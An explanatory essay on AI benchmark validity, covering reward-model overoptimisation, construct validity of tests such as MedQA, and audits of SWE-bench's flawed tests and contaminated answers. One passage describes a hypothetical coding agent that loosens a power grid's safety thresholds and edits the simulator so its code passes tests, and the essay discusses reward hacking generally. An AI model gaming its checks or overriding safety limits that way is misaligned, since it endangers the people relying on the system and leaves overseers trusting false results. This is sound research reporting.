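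El-Mhamdi and Hoang's most concrete example is a simulated recommendation algorithm. The measure underestimates how easily users are hooked by what they have already watched. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the setting with the highest measured score gives users a satisfaction of 986 on the simulation's scale, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that the example is a toy, but a careful team could easily make the same kind of error.

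### The reward-model experiments

The best-known measurements of this effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. They studied how a chatbot's true quality changes as developers optimise it against a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and then optimised the chatbot against the proxies.

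They did this in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which is the winner-picking described at the start of this section. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the chatbot towards answers with higher proxy scores. With both methods, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Pushing past the peak is usually called overoptimisation.

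To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the chatbot's answers from where they started. Their distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so it grows very slowly with the number of samples: about 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. These formulas fitted the gold reward well:

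- best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d* × (*a* − *b* × log *d*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* is how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and *b* is how quickly the gains shrink as optimisation continues. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The team chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and found that it still fit at *n* = 60,000, which is better evidence than a curve fitted after seeing all the data.

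Larger proxy models and more training data gave a higher peak and less overoptimisation. A larger chatbot started better and gained less than a smaller one, but the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. The team also tried the common practice of penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point. In their set-up this worked no better than stopping early, although they warned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings.

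Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall in the gold reward, because under that model the expected goal rises whenever the measure does. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Kwa and colleagues checked whether heavy tails could be responsible by examining the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and by searching for texts with extremely high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They concluded that the errors probably depend on the goal, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it bad. This is compatible with Gao's explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they measured the tail of the score and not of the error, and OpenAI's models may have been different.

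The gold reward was itself a model's output, so the experiments don't measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want. They are also old by the standards of the field.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the original, and trained the proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases that square root by only about 40%. The plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both fitted far better than a straight line.

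Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit on the achievable gain in a simplified model where true rewards are normally distributed. The limit depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Moving further from the starting point than the data can support gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. They compare the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the model at the start of this section.

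Other later work shows that rise-and-fall is only one possible pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so picking the best of more samples never hurts. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns for methods like best-of-*n*: true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

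They claim to prove that true quality changes direction at most once as the number of samples grows, but the claim is too general. If it held, a developer who saw true quality start to fall would know that the best point had passed. Suppose answers are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The chance that the highest-ranked answer is good is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 14% with twenty and 95% with 3,000. I don't know how often real reward models behave like this.

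An average can also hide a worsening failure. *CriticHack* (2026), on robots trained against a learned visual reward, describes a case where task success rises while one kind of failure becomes more common. Someone waiting for the success rate to peak would miss it. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning models, proposes tracking the correlation between proxy and true reward during training and treating a drift towards zero as a warning. Such a drift seems like a sensible reason to look closer, but the correlation also falls in the benign case, where the goal keeps improving.

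### Is it safer to limit capability?

If quality peaks and then falls, stopping early is better than optimising as hard as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a general argument of this kind about very capable AI agents that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests, which could do far more damage than an incompetent agent could manage.

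A designer can forbid any one of these tricks after noticing it, but according to Marklund and colleagues, there are too many to list. They prove that, under their assumptions, a safe objective must contain more information about the designer's true preferences as particular outcomes get harder to bring about. If even a very capable agent could achieve any given outcome only one time in a million, the designer has to specify something like a million safe outcomes as fallbacks. With less information than that, an agent that optimises perfectly will do worse than one that acts without knowing anything.

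The more hopeful result is called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, some objective, optimised to a limited degree, beats uninformed behaviour, provided that some uninformed options are better than others. The proof shows that this level of optimisation exists, but not how to find it.

I think this is a better argument for stopping early than for expecting catastrophe. The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about a slightly different one. An extension lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes but not at all between them. Real reward models generalise imperfectly across all outcomes, and nobody has shown how much that reduces the information needed. The theorems also assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance, but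 Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it as the agent works.

### How much of this applies to benchmark scores

The theorems' results about what happens as *M* goes to infinity don't literally apply to benchmarks, because a benchmark score can't go above 100%. If the goal is the true pass rate on all tasks of some kind, the discrepancy is bounded too, so a power law can describe it only over part of its range. The discrepancy also can't be independent of the goal near the top, since a model with a true pass rate of 100% can't score above its true rate.

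A bounded score can still rise while the goal falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a chatbot with three possible answers to a prompt. Two come up 49% of the time each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third comes up 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the highest score. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. Best-of-*n* with these numbers gives the following averages.

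| Samples drawn | Proxy score | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.88 in this example, almost the same as the 0.89 in the normal example at the start. Yet picking the best of 100 worked very well there and fails badly here. Nobody could tell from the correlation which situation they were in, and a small sample would probably not help either, because the answer that causes the failure is rare.

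Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the true goal of a general-purpose AI system is too complicated to write down, so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy or predict where optimisation will start to do harm. Because of this uncertainty, they consider strong Goodhart a plausible default and want to limit how far developers optimise such systems.

Maier and colleagues are right that the theorems can't show that a measure is safe when its tails are unknown, which in practice they nearly always are. But unknown tails don't make the strong case the default, since the theorems also include benign cases. The breaking point can sometimes be predicted, too. Gao and colleagues could predict it because they had something better than the proxy to check against. Developers can often get a rough version of that by paying for careful human judgement of a sample of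 answers, much as the national test gave a check on the Texas one. Maier and colleagues' worry is much harder to answer for goals that nobody can check even at great expense, such as how a system will behave in circumstances that have never arisen.

For an ordinary benchmark, the discrepancy can be split into two parts. One part is luck in which tasks the test includes. If the tasks are a random sample, this part is close to normally distributed and its size is easy to estimate, so anyone who knows roughly how much the candidates truly differ can shrink the winner's score as in the example of the twenty versions. The other part comes from flaws in the test, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers. A larger test with the same flaws won't reduce this part, and nobody knows in advance how heavy its tail is. It is also the part most likely to be concentrated among the top scorers, so a buyer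 who can check only a few models by hand should check those, even if the benchmark has a good record for models in general.

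## Whether a benchmark measures the ability it is named after

A benchmark score can mislead even when no one has optimized for it. Suppose a test with "reasoning" in its name mostly measures memory. Its scores would be a poor guide to reasoning even for a model whose developer had never heard of the test. This problem is separate from Goodhart's law, which describes how a score becomes a worse guide to the goal once people optimize for it.

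Psychologists have worked on this problem for much longer than AI researchers, because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly either. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described the evidence needed to treat a test score as a measure of something that can't be observed directly. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Researchers often cite a high MedQA score as evidence that a model has medical knowledge.

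### Five kinds of evidence, tried on MedQA

Content evidence shows that a test's questions cover the whole construct in sensible proportions. The Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire, fully covers six of the nine criteria for depression in a 1980 American diagnostic manual, partly covers two, and omits agitation. Alaa and colleagues compared MedQA's questions with doctors' notes from a large academic hospital. MedQA put too much weight on diagnosis and too little on treatment, and its patient descriptions contained far fewer medical concepts than the real notes. Exam writers include only the details a question needs, while real notes contain many irrelevant details that can distract a language model.

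Criterion evidence compares the score with an outside result that the ability being measured should predict. Alaa and colleagues matched each question to 10 real patient notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan, then tested seven models on both the questions and the notes. The table's last column is calculated from the other three.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, if MedQA answer right | Real cases, if MedQA answer wrong |
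|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

MedQA scores would not have helped a hospital choose the best of these models. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA but first on the real cases, and the correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.06. However, seven models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, and GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes.

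Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer on MedQA does not strongly predict success on similar real cases. The last column suggests this is a little harsh. Biomerge got 49% of the real cases right where it had answered the matching question correctly, and only about 19% where it had not. So MedQA seems to show which topics a given model is good at, but not which model is better. The gap may also arise because common diseases are easier both on MedQA and in real cases. The matching is crude, since two patients on the same drug can have little else in common, and a better match might show a stronger link.

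A third kind of evidence is whether a test distinguishes the ability from others. Scores on a test of diagnosis should agree with scores on other tests of diagnosis, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree much less with scores on tests of other abilities, such as summarising notes, which is called discriminant validity. If a test correlates equally with tests of every ability, nobody has shown that it measures diagnosis in particular. Alaa and colleagues point out that models rank differently on medical benchmarks that are supposed to test the same skill, which suggests that at least some of these benchmarks don't measure it well.

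Results should also generalise to settings that differ in ways unrelated to the ability being measured. When Alaa and colleagues gave the models more answer options per question, every model's accuracy fell. This is partly because guessing gets harder with more options, but real patients don't come with a list of possible answers.

The last kind of evidence concerns the consequences of using the score. MedQA counts a missed heart attack and a missed rash as one error each, so a hospital that chose software by its MedQA score could end up with the more dangerous program. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that all these kinds of evidence bear on whether a particular interpretation of the score is justified. On this view, MedQA can be a good measure of the ability to answer exam questions even if it is a poor measure of the ability to treat patients.

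### A review of 445 benchmarks

MedQA's questions at least come from an exam that people had refined for decades, but most benchmarks have no such history. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and examines how much evidence of validity their builders offer.

The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering machine learning from 2018 to 2024 and language technology from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. The team checked the decisions of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, against human ones on a sample of 50, then used it to remove off-topic papers, which left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, one reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the construct, the tasks, the scoring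 and the claims. A second person then sorted the answers into standard categories.

About 22% of the papers never defined what they were measuring. Of the 78% that did, nearly half (47.8%) used a contested definition, as often happens with "harmlessness" in safety benchmarks. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that social scientists turn a vague idea into an explicit concept before they build an instrument to measure it, while machine learning researchers tend to skip that step.

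The choice of questions was often haphazard too. In 12.3% of the papers, the builders used only convenience samples (data that was easy to get), and in another 27.0% they partly relied on them. For example, a benchmark might reuse questions from AIME, an American maths exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle harder arithmetic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

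Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or ran statistical tests when comparing models. In the other 84%, a reader can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. About half of all the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that their benchmark was valid.

These numbers describe what papers report, which is not quite the same as how good the benchmarks are. A benchmark can be valid even if its builders never argued that it was, and an argument for validity can be bad. The coding was also fairly subjective. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight and leaves out those that AI companies released without peer review. Bean and colleagues have therefore shown that evidence of validity is usually thin, but not how inaccurate the typical score is.

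They make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular set of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Builders should define the construct. GSM8K's builders did, but they attributed the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning without separating the two. The test should measure only that construct. Arithmetic mistakes could distort the results of a reasoning test, so the builders gave their own model a calculator, but they didn't make it part of the benchmark, and others may test without one. The questions should represent the whole task. GSM8K's writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but nobody tested whether rewording a question changed a model's answer.

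The fourth recommendation is to be open about the limits of any reused data. This didn't arise for GSM8K, because its builders wrote everything from scratch. The fifth is to prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret. GSM8K's builders didn't, and models later did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. Builders should also compare models statistically and analyse the models' errors. GSM8K's builders did only the first. Last, builders should explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of something that matters. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school maths, but say its link to logical reasoning in general needs more explanation.

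### The dispute over general benchmarks

Claims about what a benchmark measures get harder to defend as they get broader. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2021 paper, argues that no benchmark can measure a general ability such as language understanding. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world and finds that a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

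The paper criticizes GLUE, a collection of English-language tests whose name includes the words "General Language Understanding". Its builders collected about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. They did not start from a list of the skills that understanding requires, and the tests largely missed some of those skills, such as handling negation. The paper also criticizes ImageNet, whose creators wanted to map the whole world of objects. In its 2011 version, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

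People still made large claims based on these tests. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that one of its models had scored higher than the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

The criticism of how GLUE's builders chose their tasks is convincing. The broader claim, that a finite test cannot measure something general, is too strong, because it would also rule out every exam that samples from a larger subject. A test of 500 words can estimate the size of someone's vocabulary very well if the words are chosen at random from a dictionary. Language understanding has no comparable list to sample from, which makes a general benchmark hard to justify, but not impossible. The paper's practical advice holds whether or not the broader claim is true. It recommends benchmarks for concrete tasks with a known use, and methods such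 as audits and error analysis for broader questions about what a model can do.

### Which conclusions a score supports

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* offers a way to be more exact about this. A benchmark score on its own says only how a model did on those questions under that scoring rule. Any further conclusion needs extra assumptions, and somebody has to defend them. The paper writes this as

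*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is the assumptions, *I* is the conclusion, and ∧ means "and". Stronger conclusions generally need more assumptions.

| Conclusion | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model would score about the same on new questions from the same source | The questions are a large random sample, and nobody used them to build the model |
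| It would do as well on other tests of the same task | Its performance holds up when the data, the problem or the scoring rule changes |
| It is this good at the task itself | The questions represent the task, and the scoring reflects success at it |
| It would be this useful in a certain job | The scoring reflects what errors cost in that job, and the test resembles the job |
| No model could do much better | The models tried were varied enough, and the data include everything relevant |

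On ImageNet, reported error rates fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. The 2015 figure measures error on ImageNet's own categories and pictures, not on pictures in general. Of the contest's 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds, and models lose a lot of accuracy on pictures collected slightly differently. But a model that beats another on ImageNet usually beats it elsewhere too, so the scores do support the weaker conclusion that methods improved.

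Weather forecasting has a much better benchmark in most respects. WeatherBench uses global records, its designers chose the tasks from meteorological theory, and its test data change every year. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading conventional forecasting system on several of WeatherBench's measures. That isn't enough reason for an energy company to switch. Overestimating tomorrow's sunshine could cause a blackout, while underestimating it only wastes some fuel, but the standard scoring treats the two errors alike. The company also needs to know how uncertain a forecast is, which GraphCast does not provide. Users can add scoring rules to WeatherBench that reflect these needs.

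The last row of the table comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology contest. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict how 15-year-olds' lives had turned out, using 15 years of survey data on about 4,200 families. All of them did badly. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Limits in the data may explain these scores better than the unpredictability of lives does. The sample was small for a dataset with nearly 13,000 variables, and when researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, they found causes that the survey had missed. One child with surprisingly good grades had strong support from people outside the immediate family. When every model does poorly on a benchmark, the result can therefore reflect what the test left out, so the same caution applies to using low AI scores to argue that a task is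 beyond machines.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

With enough benchmarks, researchers can check some of these assumptions statistically. If maths tests agree with one another more than they agree with history tests, that is evidence of a distinct mathematical ability. Psychologists formalise this with a latent-factor model:

*x* = *L f* + *e*

Here *x* is the list of a test-taker's scores, *f* is a shorter list of hidden abilities, and *L* is a table of weights showing how much each test depends on each ability. *e* is error specific to each test, caused, for example, by confusing instructions. Software finds the weights that best explain the correlations among the scores.

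In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) fitted such a model to the scores of 4,395 language models from a public leaderboard. The scores covered 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. A single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common, and it had a larger weight than any other factor on 15 of the 19 tasks. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in human intelligence.

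Kearns thinks this factor is largely a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of adjustable parameters. Larger models do better on most tasks, following fairly regular patterns called scaling laws, and nothing comparable holds for people. A statistical method designed for people doesn't account for size, so researchers who apply it to models may mistake the effect of size for an ability.

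A method from computer science, developed by Ruan and colleagues, has the opposite fault. It summarises the scores with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that capture the most variation, and uses those combinations to predict results on other tasks. This amounts to setting *e* to zero, so if a model does badly on a test because it mishandles the answer format, the method treats the low score as a lack of ability.

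In Kearns's combined model, size influences the hidden abilities and the abilities influence the scores, with room for error. The curve between ability and score is S-shaped, because weak models can't fall much below guessing and strong ones can't exceed 100%. To test the combined model, Kearns held out one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the weakest 80% of models on the held-out task to work out how scores on it depended on those abilities, and tried to predict the scores of the top 20%.

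The average squared error was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for Ruan's method and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The combined model was more accurate than Ruan's method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both methods' advantage over size alone is much more convincing, since each was more accurate on all 19 tasks. Scores on other benchmarks evidently contain information about a model's abilities that its size does not.

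That result is also evidence that the general factor reflects more than size. Size explained a little under half of the variation in the factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. In the combined model, the dominant factor splits into three, which explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the split to including size, but a version with the S-shaped curve and without size gave nearly the same result, so the curve seems to be the main cause.

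The factor could still be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Years of schooling predict scores on a vocabulary test, but the test still measures vocabulary. If larger models are better at nearly everything, they have more general ability, and size is part of the reason.

The sample limits all of these conclusions. The leaderboard's models had only 64 distinct architectures, and near-copies don't provide independent evidence. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 partly for this reason, while Kearns kept every model with complete results. All 19 tasks were multiple-choice puzzles, so the factors may not apply to longer or more realistic work.

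### Can standards for human tests apply to models?

A more basic objection is that these methods were not meant for computers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that psychologists calibrate a test to a particular population, and that reading a model's score on it as a human-like trait is an "ontological error". A medical student who passes the licensing exam has usually spent years around patients. A model may have read thousands of exam questions and little else relevant, so the same score can mean something quite different.

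François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can solve an intelligence test's puzzles themselves and write the solution into a program, as with the ANALOGY program in the 1960s, so a high score mostly reflects the programmer's intelligence.

Models' abilities also seem to cluster differently from people's. The leading theory of human abilities, Cattell–Horn–Carroll, treats reasoning and working memory as separate abilities that tend to go together in people. Some studies suggest that language models can do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. When Ilić and Gignac tried to sort leaderboard tests by the human categories, they could not get an acceptable fit.

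Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, would start from theories of human abilities. A nomological network is a map of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable results, and on this account the map gives a word like "reasoning" its meaning. Readers will understand the word in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so it makes sense to start with the human map and revise it as results come in. If the scores don't fit, either the benchmark or the map could be wrong, and no statistical test can determine which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. The danger is that researchers will discard good benchmarks because models' scores don't follow human patterns.

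Kearns prefers to start from models' scores and warns against adopting the theory of human abilities in full. This seems safer for finding out how models' abilities are organised, but someone still has to name the resulting factors, which reintroduces the human meanings.

The objection is strong against human tests and human theories, but much weaker against the standards themselves. Sühr and Chollet both want new tests for AI, and Chollet would build them using psychologists' methods of test design. The evidence that models' abilities cluster differently came from checking which scores go together, as convergent and discriminant validity require. Criterion evidence doesn't need a theory of how abilities relate, so Alaa and colleagues could compare exam answers with patient notes without deciding what medical knowledge is.

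A psychologist can infer a good deal about a person from a few test scores, because decades of data show what tends to go with those scores. For models, each broad conclusion needs its own evidence, and that evidence soon goes out of date. The leaderboard that Kearns used stopped taking submissions in March 2025 because its six benchmarks did not cover the reasoning and agent abilities of newer models.

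## Wrong graders and leaked answers: the SWE-bench audits

A benchmark can test the right ability and still give wrong scores if its grader rejects correct answers or if models saw the answers during training. SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, had both problems. For about two years, AI companies put its scores in their launch announcements. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support from a version it had helped build and, five months later, from the replacement it had recommended.

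### How a bug report becomes a test question

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and work on it together. Someone who finds a bug in a project posts a description, known as an issue. A programmer submits a fix, often with automatic tests to show that it works, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they approve. A benchmark can then use the issue as the question, the merged fix as the correct answer and the tests as the grader.

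For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged changes that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests on the code before and after each fix and dropped any task where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

The model gets the issue and the project's code from before the fix, but it doesn't see the tests. After it edits the code, the grader runs two groups of tests: ones that failed on the old code and should now pass, which shows that the bug is gone, and ones that already passed and should still pass, which shows that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets no credit if any of these tests fail. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

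SWE-bench's tests can be unfair because the programmers who wrote them were checking one particular fix that they could see, not grading solutions from people who couldn't see it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. The issue reports that the library ignores a certain setting. To pass, a model must make the library show a warning about that setting, worded exactly as the programmers agreed in a discussion the model can't read.

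### The 2024 filter

OpenAI was using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a benchmark that underestimated their abilities was a safety problem. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. If any of them reported a serious problem, OpenAI dropped the task.

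Reviewers found vague descriptions in 38.3% of the tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. The filter removed 68.3% of tasks overall, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remainder to form SWE-bench Verified. Its GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The new tasks were somewhat easier on average, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the filter removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

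OpenAI also warned in 2024 that models had probably trained on the public code the tasks came from, a problem that reviewing the tasks could not fix.

### The tasks that models kept failing

By February 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The remaining failures might have been due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the tasks to be seriously flawed.

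| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

A narrow test rejects working code because of a detail missing from the task description. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to add information about data types to the diagrams. The programmer who originally did this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, so a model's correct solution fails if it doesn't include a function with the same name.

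A wide test checks for work that nobody asked the model to do. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the original programmer fixed three issues with one change. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% is the share of flawed tasks among those OpenAI audited, which were only the tasks that a strong model struggled with. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* mistakenly applied it to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests reject every honest solution, a system with no leaked knowledge could score at most 83.6%.

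That ceiling is approximate, because a model might guess a function name from the style of the surrounding code, and engineers can disagree about what a competent programmer should infer. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading submissions had solved, and found 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%.

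As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the 5–10% estimate. OpenAI's estimate deserves more weight because it comes from more reviewers and more tasks. Still, the gap between the two is a fair indication of how much calling a test unfair depends on judgement.

Both reviews started from tasks that models had failed, so they were good at finding tests that reject correct code but nearly useless for finding tests that accept bad code. Tests of the second kind exist too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed PRs that had passed the tests and would not have merged many of them.

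### Answers from memory

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, is hard to avoid with tasks like these because AI companies train their models on public code. Once a project merges a fix, every later version of the project contains it, so a model can learn the answer even if its developer removes every copy of the benchmark from its training data. Brand and Denain point out that half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, and that nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, which a coding model has very likely seen many times.

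OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had probably added the parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information comes from Django's release notes, and it was enough for the model to pass an unfair test.

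To check more widely for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix, and had 15 turns to elicit details of the task from the other model. It could change the instructions and questions it sent, as well as the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the other model had produced. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

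The targets were models from three companies:

- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the ID of a Django task and part of a sentence from its description, about usernames. It reproduced the fix exactly, including a check on the password that the hint had not mentioned.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of a change to astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and method, and quoted four lines of code and the programmer's comment above them word for word.
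- Google's Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task. It gave details of the description and the complete fix, with the correct line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most striking because the prompt contained nothing about the bug. The Claude example is weaker than it looks because the astropy fix only deleted the quoted lines, which any model taking the test can read in the code it receives. Even so, knowing which lines to delete is most of the answer.

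The probe shows that all three models had memorised something, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong contamination for each model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who studied two older coding benchmarks and found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the tasks most and least like their training data. This gap does not measure memorisation alone, because common problems tend to be both easy and well represented in training data.

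The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. That may be true, but OpenAI's clearest evidence was against its own model, and anyone can look up the pylint and sympy tests.

### Scores that are too high

Narrow tests and leaked answers push a score in opposite directions, so it might seem that they partly cancel out. They do in the average, but the combination turns some of the tasks into tests of memory. Let *s* be the share of tasks that are sound, *p* the share of the sound tasks that a model solves, and *q* the share of the flawed tasks that it passes anyway. Then

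score = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *q*

For a model with no leaked knowledge, *q* should be close to zero, so the score can't go much above *s*. If the score is above *s*, the model must have passed at least (score − *s*) / (1 − *s*) of the flawed tasks, even if it solved every sound one. Such a score is a warning that either the model has leaked knowledge, it is guessing unstated requirements remarkably well, or the auditors marked sound tasks as flawed.

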